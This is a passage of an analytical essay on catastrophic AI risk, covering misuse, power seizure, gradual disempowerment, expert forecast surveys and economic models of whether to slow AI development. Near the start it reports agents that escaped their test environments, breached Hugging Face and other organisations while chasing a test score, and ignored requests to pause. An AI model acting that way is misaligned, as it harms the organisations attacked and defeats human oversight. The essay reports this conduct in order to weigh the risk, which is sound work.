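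The incident is good evidence for part of Carlsmith's argument. A leading company trained a useful system that pursued something its developers did not want, and ordinary tests did not reveal the problem in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public. Anadolu Agency reported the same month that Anthropic's models had also breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

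It is much weaker evidence that such a failure would grow into a catastrophe. The agents were pursuing a better test score, not lasting power, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The group was also disorganised, with agents getting in each other's way and ignoring requests to pause. People stopped the agents once they understood what was happening, and OpenAI later delayed some of its training.

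However, the agents' harmless motives offer limited comfort, because they did real damage while pursuing a trivial goal. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack, but the outside investigators did not assess those safeguards or how much of OpenAI's systems the agents had compromised. They looked almost entirely at one week of activity.

### Deliberate misuse

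AI could also cause a disaster by doing exactly what its user wants. For example, it could supply some of the expertise that a person who wants to start a pandemic might lack. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also discusses the risk from drone swarms and from weapons that nobody has thought of yet. Perfect alignment with the user would make this risk worse, because the system would help anyone who used it.

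Many biologists doubt that information is the main obstacle, since laboratory work depends on practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The participants then attempted harmless tasks that together resembled the work needed to produce a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the central tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, and the difference was not significant.

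Those percentages represent only four and five people, so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The group with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It can't show what newer models would do, or how much AI would help an expert.

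Developers' judgements have since become more worrying. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The uplift claim does not contradict the trial, because a well-funded team already has the practical skills that a beginner lacks. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and no published trial has tested 2026 models in the same way.

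Misuse could kill a very large number of people, but it is harder to show that it would cause an existential catastrophe. An attack would have to kill nearly everyone, including people in remote places, or do so much damage that the survivors could never rebuild. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions would be among the worst events in history, but the survivors might still be able to rebuild.

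### Seizure of power by a small group

Dictators have always needed other people's cooperation, and people can withhold it. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign or leak secrets, and workers can strike. If AI systems did these people's jobs, a ruler could do without their consent. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this risk "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence, and they treat it as separate from a takeover by AI itself. Solving alignment would not remove the risk, since AI would be most useful to a small group if it obeyed them completely.

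AI could also make such a regime last. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides or a foreign power invaded. Automated soldiers might never change sides, a worldwide regime would have no foreign enemies, and AI could carry on the ruler's policies after his death. The best evidence for this route is how often governments have fallen when their own forces abandoned them, because AI could remove that check. No group has yet used AI to take over a country.

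Competition is the main reason to doubt that a group will use AI to seize power. Several companies and countries have advanced AI, so any group that tried would face rivals with similar tools. Amodei also thinks AI could help dissidents organise if governments couldn't censor it. But competition protects people only while the competitors have similar capabilities. If AI sped up its own development, a lead of a few months could become a decisive advantage.

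Remedies for misuse can conflict with remedies for seizure of power. Giving many people access to the strongest AI makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it also gives more people the means to do harm. Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and then share the benefits with countries that support the coalition. This could protect people from powerful dictatorships, but it would also give a few governments an unusual amount of power. The plan's safety would therefore depend on those governments remaining democratic.

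### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose their influence even if no AI system rebelled and nobody staged a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Voting and boycotts give people some explicit control, but much of their influence comes from being needed as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

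If AI did most of the work, a company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that didn't. Young people would have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon do, which would make employers rely on AI even more. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Those companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws could make them richer still. Kulveit and colleagues expect each of these changes to make the others harder to resist.

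In the milder version, people grow richer and remain comfortable but have less and less say, and most economic activity eventually serves AI systems' purposes. In the worse version, AI outbids people for land and energy, and they struggle to afford basic necessities even though economic statistics look strong. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction. They point out that even the cruellest past regimes collapsed if they failed to keep enough people alive and working, and that this limit would no longer apply.

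Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Some political scientists argue that governments with large oil revenues are less accountable because they depend less on taxes, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These cases suggest that needing its citizens helps keep a government accountable, and that strong institutions can partly make up for the loss of that need.

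Direct evidence about AI is still limited. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how real conversations with chatbots can reduce people's control over their own beliefs and actions. It suggests that the loss of human control could begin before AI works alone. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working without it, even if the teams' output reflected human values less well. That is a plausible early step, but relying on a chatbot for advice is far from losing control of the economy.

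Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people would fight back against gradual disempowerment. He argues that they would form movements, pass laws and come into conflict over AI, and might do so even before the technology arrived, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause a panic by withdrawing their money. In his view, accounts of gradual disempowerment include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows them down, so society seems to slide towards disaster without serious opposition.

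This makes a smooth, unnoticed decline much less likely, but it does not make the outcome safe. Strikes and tax revolts work because employers and governments need people, and people would be losing that leverage. Resistance would therefore be most likely to succeed early, while the harm was still small and easy to dismiss. Jedlička also warns that conflict over AI could be one of the most damaging consequences.

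### Why the stakes rise with the size of the change

A larger change widens the gap between the best and worst outcomes, though it isn't necessarily a change for the worse. If AI matters about as much as the internet, a good outcome might make people somewhat richer and healthier, and a bad one might bring unemployment, fraud and worse politics. People would still run their institutions and could repair much of the damage. If AI could end most disease and multiply the world's output many times over, the good outcome would be enormously better, but the bad one would also be worse because AI that powerful could remove people's ability to repair anything.

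The abilities that create the benefits of advanced AI also create much of the danger. AI that runs laboratories without human help could develop cures or weapons. AI that does everyone's work could free people from drudgery or leave them without bargaining power. Extinction would also be a greater loss the better the future could have been, because it would destroy everything that future would have contained.

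Speed makes mistakes more likely. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers had almost two weeks to find a peaceful solution. His brother Robert later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led them to choose a very different and far riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare rapid technological progress to an ordinary century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

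The best and worst outcomes are far apart, and the result could fall between them. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the "all or nothing" view, in which either misaligned AI takes over or aligned AI solves every other problem. Developers might align AI and cure most diseases while governments let a few companies claim the resources of space, or let people mistreat digital beings that could suffer. A superintelligent adviser could help with some of these decisions, but others will come before one exists. An agreement to share power, for example, is much easier to reach while nobody knows who will have the most.

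## How likely do forecasters think each outcome is?

The most detailed attempt to estimate the probability of these outcomes, which range from slightly faster economic growth to human extinction, is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes a group of 339 experts made up of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. The Institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Most of these superforecasters finished in the top 2% of a US intelligence research agency's geopolitical forecasting tournament.

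### The panel's forecast for 2040

In April and May 2026, the panel estimated how likely AI was to reach each level of Silver's scale by the end of 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute gives average probabilities for the top three levels, and the first row of the table shows the remaining probability.

| Level | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or below, such as social media | 30% | 34.5% |
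| 8, such as electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, such as agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, such as the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The survey also lists the Industrial Revolution as an example of level 9, so the top two levels roughly correspond to transformative AI. Experts give that a 35% chance by 2040, and superforecasters 31.5%.

Experts and superforecasters have both raised their forecasts since summer 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The level that superforecasters most often chose as the most likely outcome rose from 7 in 2025 to 8 in 2026. The public's mean rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25. Individually, 74% of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

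The 11% average for level 10 could also come from a few experts who consider it likely and a majority who consider it almost impossible, so the typical expert may not give it 11%. Across the panel's first three surveys, about half the variation in experts' numerical forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The question is about "net impact", which people could interpret differently. Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases and cause several wars might subtract the harm from the benefit, or might count both as impact. A person could also expect AI to reach level 10 eventually but give it a low probability because most of the change would come after the 2040 deadline.

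### Why an 11% chance could matter most

The experts' mean forecast is close to level 8, but most of the impact they expect could come from level 10. Suppose each level really has ten times the impact of the one below, and count the impact of a level-8 technology as 1. Level 9 then counts as 10 and level 10 as 100. If everything below level 8 counts as level 7, the expected impact is

$$0.30 \times 0.1 + 0.35 \times 1 + 0.24 \times 10 + 0.11 \times 100 = 13.78$$

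Level 10 contributes 11 of the 13.78, or about 80%. An impact of 13.78 corresponds to about 9.1 on the scale, a full level above the experts' mean forecast. The two figures differ because the step from 9 to 10 counts the same as the step from 7 to 8 in an average of levels, but a hundred times as much in an average of impacts.

The result depends on taking the factor of ten literally. The next table repeats the calculation with smaller factors.

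| Impact of each level compared with the one below | Share from level 7 or below | Share from level 8 | Share from level 9 | Share from level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | less than 1% | 3% | 17% | 80% |
| 3 times | 5% | 16% | 33% | 46% |
| 2 times | 11% | 25% | 34% | 31% |

The panel probably did not apply the factor of ten consistently. The survey calls the scale only "roughly logarithmic" and describes each level in words and examples. An expert who gave level 10 a 10% chance may have been thinking of something as important as the rise of humans, without considering whether that was exactly a hundred times as important as electricity.

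The 11% is also uncertain. If the true figure were half as large and the other half moved to level 8, the expected impact would fall by about 40%. Still, level 10 accounts for nearly a third of the expected impact even when each level has only twice the impact of the one below, so a forecast based only on the most likely outcome leaves out a large part of the impact the experts expect. The calculation doesn't show whether that impact would be good or bad.

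### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

The panel also considers three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

- In the *slow* scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
- In the *moderate* scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days, run most of a customer service department and drive a car anywhere a person can.
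- In the *rapid* scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people. It completes years of research in days, weeks or months, writes prize-winning novels and runs companies as well as highly competent chief executives.

In the first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The Institute first presented these figures as probabilities of the scenarios, but revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out the difference.

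The difference can be large. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her estimate of the share choosing "rapid" is therefore 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10% = 25%. Another expert might give rapid progress a 50% chance but expect only half the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and nobody to choose it if it doesn't. His estimate is also 25%. Some panel members may have missed the distinction and given their own probabilities, so the results are hard to interpret.

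*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* avoids this problem by asking for the probability of each scenario directly. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance and slow progress 38.6%. Even in the slow scenario, AI can reliably do half of all eight-hour programming jobs. That would make it better than OpenAI's agents were in October 2026, when they still failed at most research tasks of four to eight hours. But the survey offered nothing slower, so someone who expected AI to stop improving would also have had to choose "slow".

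The panel's median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, using the Institute's demanding definition. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it will do so by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Experts therefore seem to consider a level-9 change by 2040 more likely than AGI, although the comparison is rough because one figure is a mean and the other combines medians.

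### What they expect for the economy and health

Even if AI progress is rapid, economists expect modest US growth of 3.5% a year, and the wider group of experts forecasts about 4%. In that scenario, the economists also expect the share of adults who are working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall, or around 10 million lost jobs. These would be major changes, but the US economy grew about as fast after the Second World War, and the share of adults in the workforce was lower before women entered it in large numbers.

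Growth of 3.5% or 4% a year is far below the 30% that counts as explosive, even though AI in this scenario outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. These forecasts make sense only if bottlenecks or slow adoption hold back most of the possible gain. The study also finds that experts disagree more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it will arrive. If so, another year of rapidly rising benchmark scores would not resolve their disagreement about those effects.

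The panel was a little more optimistic about growth in a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 and gives a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%, which is still a third of the explosive rate.

The same experts expect large benefits for health. They forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. They expect US life expectancy, now 79, to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. Amodei considers 150 possible. In most groups and scenarios, the median forecast is that people's satisfaction with their lives worldwide will barely change by 2040.

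### Forecasts of catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has run the best-known survey of AI researchers since 2016. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, in which the median answer was 5%. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high estimates. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%.

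The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026. Other surveys ask about different events, so their results are not directly comparable. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds.

| Who answered | Event | Probability |
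|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | 10% (median) |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 10% (median) |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Catastrophic outcomes by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | More than 10% for each of 18 risks |

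A pandemic that killed a billion people would count as a catastrophe in the panel's survey but not necessarily in the AI Impacts survey, because humanity could recover. A permanent loss of control that killed nobody would count only in the AI Impacts survey. The 272 experts considered much smaller disasters, and a financial loss alone could count. A headline that experts see a "10% risk of AI catastrophe" could therefore refer to any of three different events.

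The panel's estimate of catastrophe risk is five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, but speed may not cause the whole difference. A world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways too. For example, governments might have regulated AI less or companies might have competed harder, and either could raise the risk by itself.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

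The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on subjects relevant to existential risk. Participants made forecasts, exchanged arguments and then had a chance to revise their estimates, which surveys rarely allow.

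The two groups remained far apart after months of discussion. In the final forecasts, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%. The groups seem to have started with different assumptions about how often the world changes in unprecedented ways, and they could not test those assumptions by exchanging arguments. It seems less likely that one side lacked facts, because the discussion should then have closed much of the gap.

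Neither group is clearly more reliable. AI experts know the subject better, but people who already worry about extinction may be more likely to become experts. Superforecasters have made accurate predictions, but mostly about politics and over much shorter periods. The tournament also ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so either group's estimates may have changed since.

### Past forecasts of AI progress

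Experts have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI system to score 75% by 2030 on the main tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on the hardest tier, which the forecast did not include. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

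AI researchers' long-range forecasts have also moved earlier. AI Impacts asks them by what year there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If people are using all the available evidence, their revisions should be hard to predict, and about as many should move the date later as earlier. Three revisions are too few to prove a bias, but the last two were large.

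These errors are not a reason to raise every probability. They concern what AI can do in tests, and because of the gap between benchmarks and real work, its effects could still arrive as slowly as the experts expect. Some forecasts, including AI 2027's numerical predictions for 2025, have also overestimated the pace of progress.

### Wording and who answers

Small differences in wording can change a forecast by decades. In its latest survey, AI Impacts also asked when people could automate every occupation, and the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, so the gap is hard to justify. AI Impacts doesn't know why it is so large, although the questions define the milestones differently. At least some of these researchers don't seem to have a settled date in mind, and may be working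 out an answer that depends on how the question is worded.

Most of the people invited to these surveys never answer. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in 2024 and received replies from about 10%. It chose people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal, so it probably missed many researchers at the top AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel listed about 4,000 potential experts, and 280 of them had completed at least one survey by the time of its first report. The Institute adjusted its results to match the characteristics of the people it wanted to study, and its main conclusions stayed the same. But the adjustment can't fully correct for traits the Institute couldn't observe, such as how worried people already were about AI.

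Interviews with insiders are even less representative. The Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published by SMARTmania, describes videos that the nonprofit Palisade Research made with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative. The interviews show that some well-informed people are very worried, but not how common that worry is.

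### Events without a track record

Forecasters usually earn trust by making many predictions and then checking them. The panel pays for accuracy on questions that have a clear answer. But the Institute has said it will never score the question about Silver's scale, because the answer is subjective, so it rewards the most thoughtful explanations instead.

Forecasts of extinction are even harder to check, because nobody could check them if extinction happened, and survival would be only weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction this century at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If people are still alive in 2100, the first will have given that outcome a 99% chance and the second 90%, so the evidence will favour the first by only 1.1 to 1.

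The Institute hopes to learn whether people who make accurate short-term predictions also have distinctive views about the long term. Knowing this would help most with questions like those it can already score, such as how fast benchmark scores will rise. But someone could predict next year's benchmark scores very well and have no special insight into whether people would lose control of a superintelligence.

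AI systems don't solve this problem either. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that nobody knows how well this ability carries over to unusual ones. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 models the AI Impacts question about extinction. The models' answers probably reflect their training data, which includes the published surveys, so their agreement with the latest median among surveyed researchers is not independent confirmation.

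All this makes the exact percentages unreliable. They are still strong evidence that concern about catastrophe extends well beyond a few activists, and that many informed people consider outcomes from level 7 to level 10 possible. They are much weaker evidence that the true risk is closer to 10% than to 2% or 30%.

### Scenarios instead of probabilities

Some organisations help governments prepare for AI without estimating how likely each outcome is. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has published five scenarios for advanced AI, including a plateau, an arms race and a rapid take-off. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate sharply by 2030.

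Scenarios help people work out what they would do in each case. A labour ministry, for example, might find that retraining would be enough if AI changed jobs slowly, but that many people would need another source of income if it replaced workers quickly. Officials could then prepare for both without agreeing on which was more likely. They could also decide in advance what they would treat as signs that the faster scenario had begun.

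A detailed story can seem more convincing than a vague one, even though every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. Detail is still useful when it makes a scenario testable, as the dated predictions in AI 2027 did. Publishing five scenarios doesn't make each one 20% likely, and a government with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend preparing for each.

The panel's conditional forecasts offer a way to combine the two approaches. Its median experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Leaving out the moderate scenario for simplicity, somebody who gives rapid progress a 30% chance would get an overall risk of

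$$0.3 \times 10\% + 0.7 \times 2\% = 4.4\%$$

Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 60% would raise the total risk only to 6.8%. So two people who accepted the panel's conditional estimates could disagree strongly about how fast AI will progress and still reach fairly similar estimates of the risk.

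## Do these possibilities justify developing AI more slowly?

Two people who agree that AI carries a 5% risk of catastrophe may still disagree about whether to slow its development. One may think that no benefit could justify that risk. The other may reply that people will also die if a slowdown delays cures.

In 2017, a group of AI researchers and other experts proposed 23 principles, known as the Asilomar AI Principles. One is that because advanced AI could be a profound change in the history of life on Earth, people should plan for and manage it "with commensurate care and resources" (quoted in Conn, 2017, *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History*). The computer scientist Toby Walsh objects that the same could be said of the steam engine, the internet or fire. He is right, but this is a reason to apply the principle more widely rather than to reject it.

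A bigger problem is that caution does not require delay. A government could spend ten times as much on safety research without slowing any AI developer down. Developing AI more slowly therefore needs a separate justification.

### What a delay has to achieve

Suppose that developing AI now carries a 10% chance of a permanent catastrophe. A delay would cut the risk to 8%, but it would also cost a fraction $c$ of the value of success, because people would get the benefits later. If success is worth $V$ and a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, going ahead has an expected value of $0.90V$ and waiting has an expected value of $0.92(1-c)V$. Waiting is better if

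$$c < 1 - \frac{0.90}{0.92} \approx 0.022$$

or about 2.2% of the value of success. $V$ cancels out, so the promise of a wonderful future is not by itself a reason to hurry. It raises the cost of waiting, but it raises the cost of a catastrophe in the same proportion.

The longest delay that 2.2% would justify depends on how long the benefits last. If they arrive evenly over 50 years, a one-year delay loses 2% of them, so the longest worthwhile delay is about 13 months. If they last a thousand years, it is about 22 years.

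The answer is much more sensitive to how far the delay lowers the risk.

| Risk after the delay (10% without it) | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|
| 12% | None, since the delay does harm |
| 10% | None |
| 9% | 1.1% |
| 8% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 9.1% |

If the risk is 10%, a delay that is equally likely to cut it to 8% or raise it to 12% leaves the expected risk unchanged. A delay makes AI safer only if people use the time to find and fix problems, and others don't use it to build something more dangerous.

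### Keeping options open

Economists have studied a similar problem with dams. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible project can be worth postponing even when its expected benefits exceed its expected costs, because waiting may reveal that the project is a mistake. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value."

A hypothetical dam would flood a valley. It would bring a net gain of 10 each decade if the valley is ordinary, but a net loss of 20 if the valley is precious. There is a 30% chance that the valley is precious, and people will find out in ten years.

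| Choice | Expected gain over two decades |
|---|---|
| Build now, with no way to remove the dam | 2 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20) = 2 |
| Wait ten years, then build only if the valley is ordinary | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Build now, and remove the dam for free if the valley is precious | 1 + 7 = 8 |

Building the dam immediately has a positive expected value, but waiting is better if the dam would be permanent. If people could remove it later, they should build it immediately. Permanently losing control of AI would be like building the permanent dam, while most ordinary mistakes with AI are more like building the removable one.

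This argument supports a delay only if people learn something useful while they wait. With AI, much of the evidence comes from building and testing systems. OpenAI learned how its agents would behave in a hacking test by running them, which a complete halt could have prevented. Waiting for proof of danger may not work either. Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that if people can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. Nobody can therefore describe in advance the routes that only a superintelligence could find.

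Waiting can also close off options. People who die during a delay cannot benefit from a later cure, and a temporary ban might be impossible to lift. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply the idea of preserving options to governments, which may lock in bad rules if they regulate too early or miss their chance if they wait too long. They recommend building the capacity to govern AI now, which keeps options open without necessarily slowing development.

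### Learning before everyone depends on the technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents the best-developed model of learning about a technology's harms. In the model, every industry can switch from an old, safe technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that have switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so more industries should switch as time passes.

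In their example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, and a disaster would come after 20 years on average. It would cost each industry between one and five times its output, and half of the industries using the technology could not abandon it. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The table applies their formula to two growth rates for the new technology.

| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of disaster | Best share of industries to have switched, at 2.6% growth | Best share, at 3.8% growth |
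|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

A more capable technology should eventually spread more slowly than a less capable one, because it does more damage when people misuse it. Also, when benefits grow quickly, most of them lie far in the future, so a late start loses little. In industries where the damage would be small, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner, although gradual adoption is still best.

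The model supports slower adoption, but it is much less informative about slower development. In the model, the new technology keeps improving whether or not anyone uses it, and society learns about the danger at the same rate either way. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use could instead speed up learning, or make a disaster more likely. They also have to assume that growth stays below the rate at which people discount the future (4% in their example), so the model cannot handle the explosive growth that some economists think AI could cause.

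Private companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. In one version of the example, a company that causes four units of damage bears only two of them, and one that causes nine bears three. In that version, with 3.8% growth, about 97% of industries would have adopted the technology after 40 years, compared with a best share of 30%. The most harmful industries might even switch first. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company.

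A tax on each industry, equal to the harm its companies ignore, would solve the problem in theory. A single tax rate for all industries could not change the order in which they adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that governments could instead let low-risk industries adopt it when they choose, but bar the others from doing so until a set date. The economist Joshua Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. His argument is good when a company can afford to compensate for the harm, but it fails if the harm bankrupts the company or leaves nobody to sue.

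### Competition between developers

Developers may also go faster than any of them would like. Suppose two companies are racing to build AGI, and each could wait a year to cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%. If both wait or both rush, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one rushes, it has a 90% chance. The table shows each company's chance of winning without a catastrophe.

| | The other company waits | The other company rushes |
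|---|---|---|
| This company waits | 0.5 × 92% = 46% | 0.1 × 90% = 9% |
| This company rushes | 0.9 × 90% = 81% | 0.5 × 90% = 45% |

Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and end up with 45%, instead of the 46% they would get if both waited. Each company loses only one percentage point, but everyone else on Earth faces two more points of risk without having a say. An agreement that both companies could verify would solve this, whereas a pause by only one would mostly let the other win.

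Making AI safer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole to take, and that selfish developers would accept a higher risk. If safety techniques spread to such a developer, it might respond by releasing its system earlier.

### Institutions that change slowly

Courts, legislatures and treaty organisations cannot easily speed up along with technology. If the last century had happened ten times faster, MacAskill and Moorhouse write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, countries would have had less than eight months to found the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the group that became the European Union. It can also take people a lifetime to learn from the failures of institutions.

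The mathematician John von Neumann had a similar worry in 1955. Nielsen quotes an essay in which von Neumann blamed the danger of modern technology on the speed of progress and asked whether people could adjust quickly enough. He did not expect any single rule to keep people safe and put his hope in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

This is a good argument for narrowing the gap in speed, either by helping governments adapt faster or by slowing AI development. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that rapid progress would be worse overall. They suggest designing institutions in advance and removing the bureaucratic obstacles that stop governments from using AI. Slower development would help too, but only if governments used the extra time. They have had decades to modernise air traffic control and have often failed to do so.

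### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year but has a fixed chance of killing everyone each year it is used. Economists typically value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. A 2% chance is as bad as losing 12%, so people should not use the AI at all.

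Even at 1%, they should eventually stop. As people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to extra consumption, and the gamble stops being worthwhile once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called $\gamma$ (gamma). When $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and when it is 3, a quarter as much.

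| $\gamma$ | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The same people facing the same technology should accept either a one-in-three chance of extinction or a one-in-fifty chance, depending on a number economists cannot measure precisely. People with little money gain more from each extra dollar, so they should accept more risk than the rich.

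In a second model, people face the whole risk at once, when they first use the AI. The table gives the highest risk that Jones finds worth taking. In the columns with longer lives, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
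| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In this model, when $\gamma$ is 2, infinite consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now, so it isn't worth more than a one-in-seven chance of dying. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide about half of that benefit anyway, which lowers the limit to about 7%.

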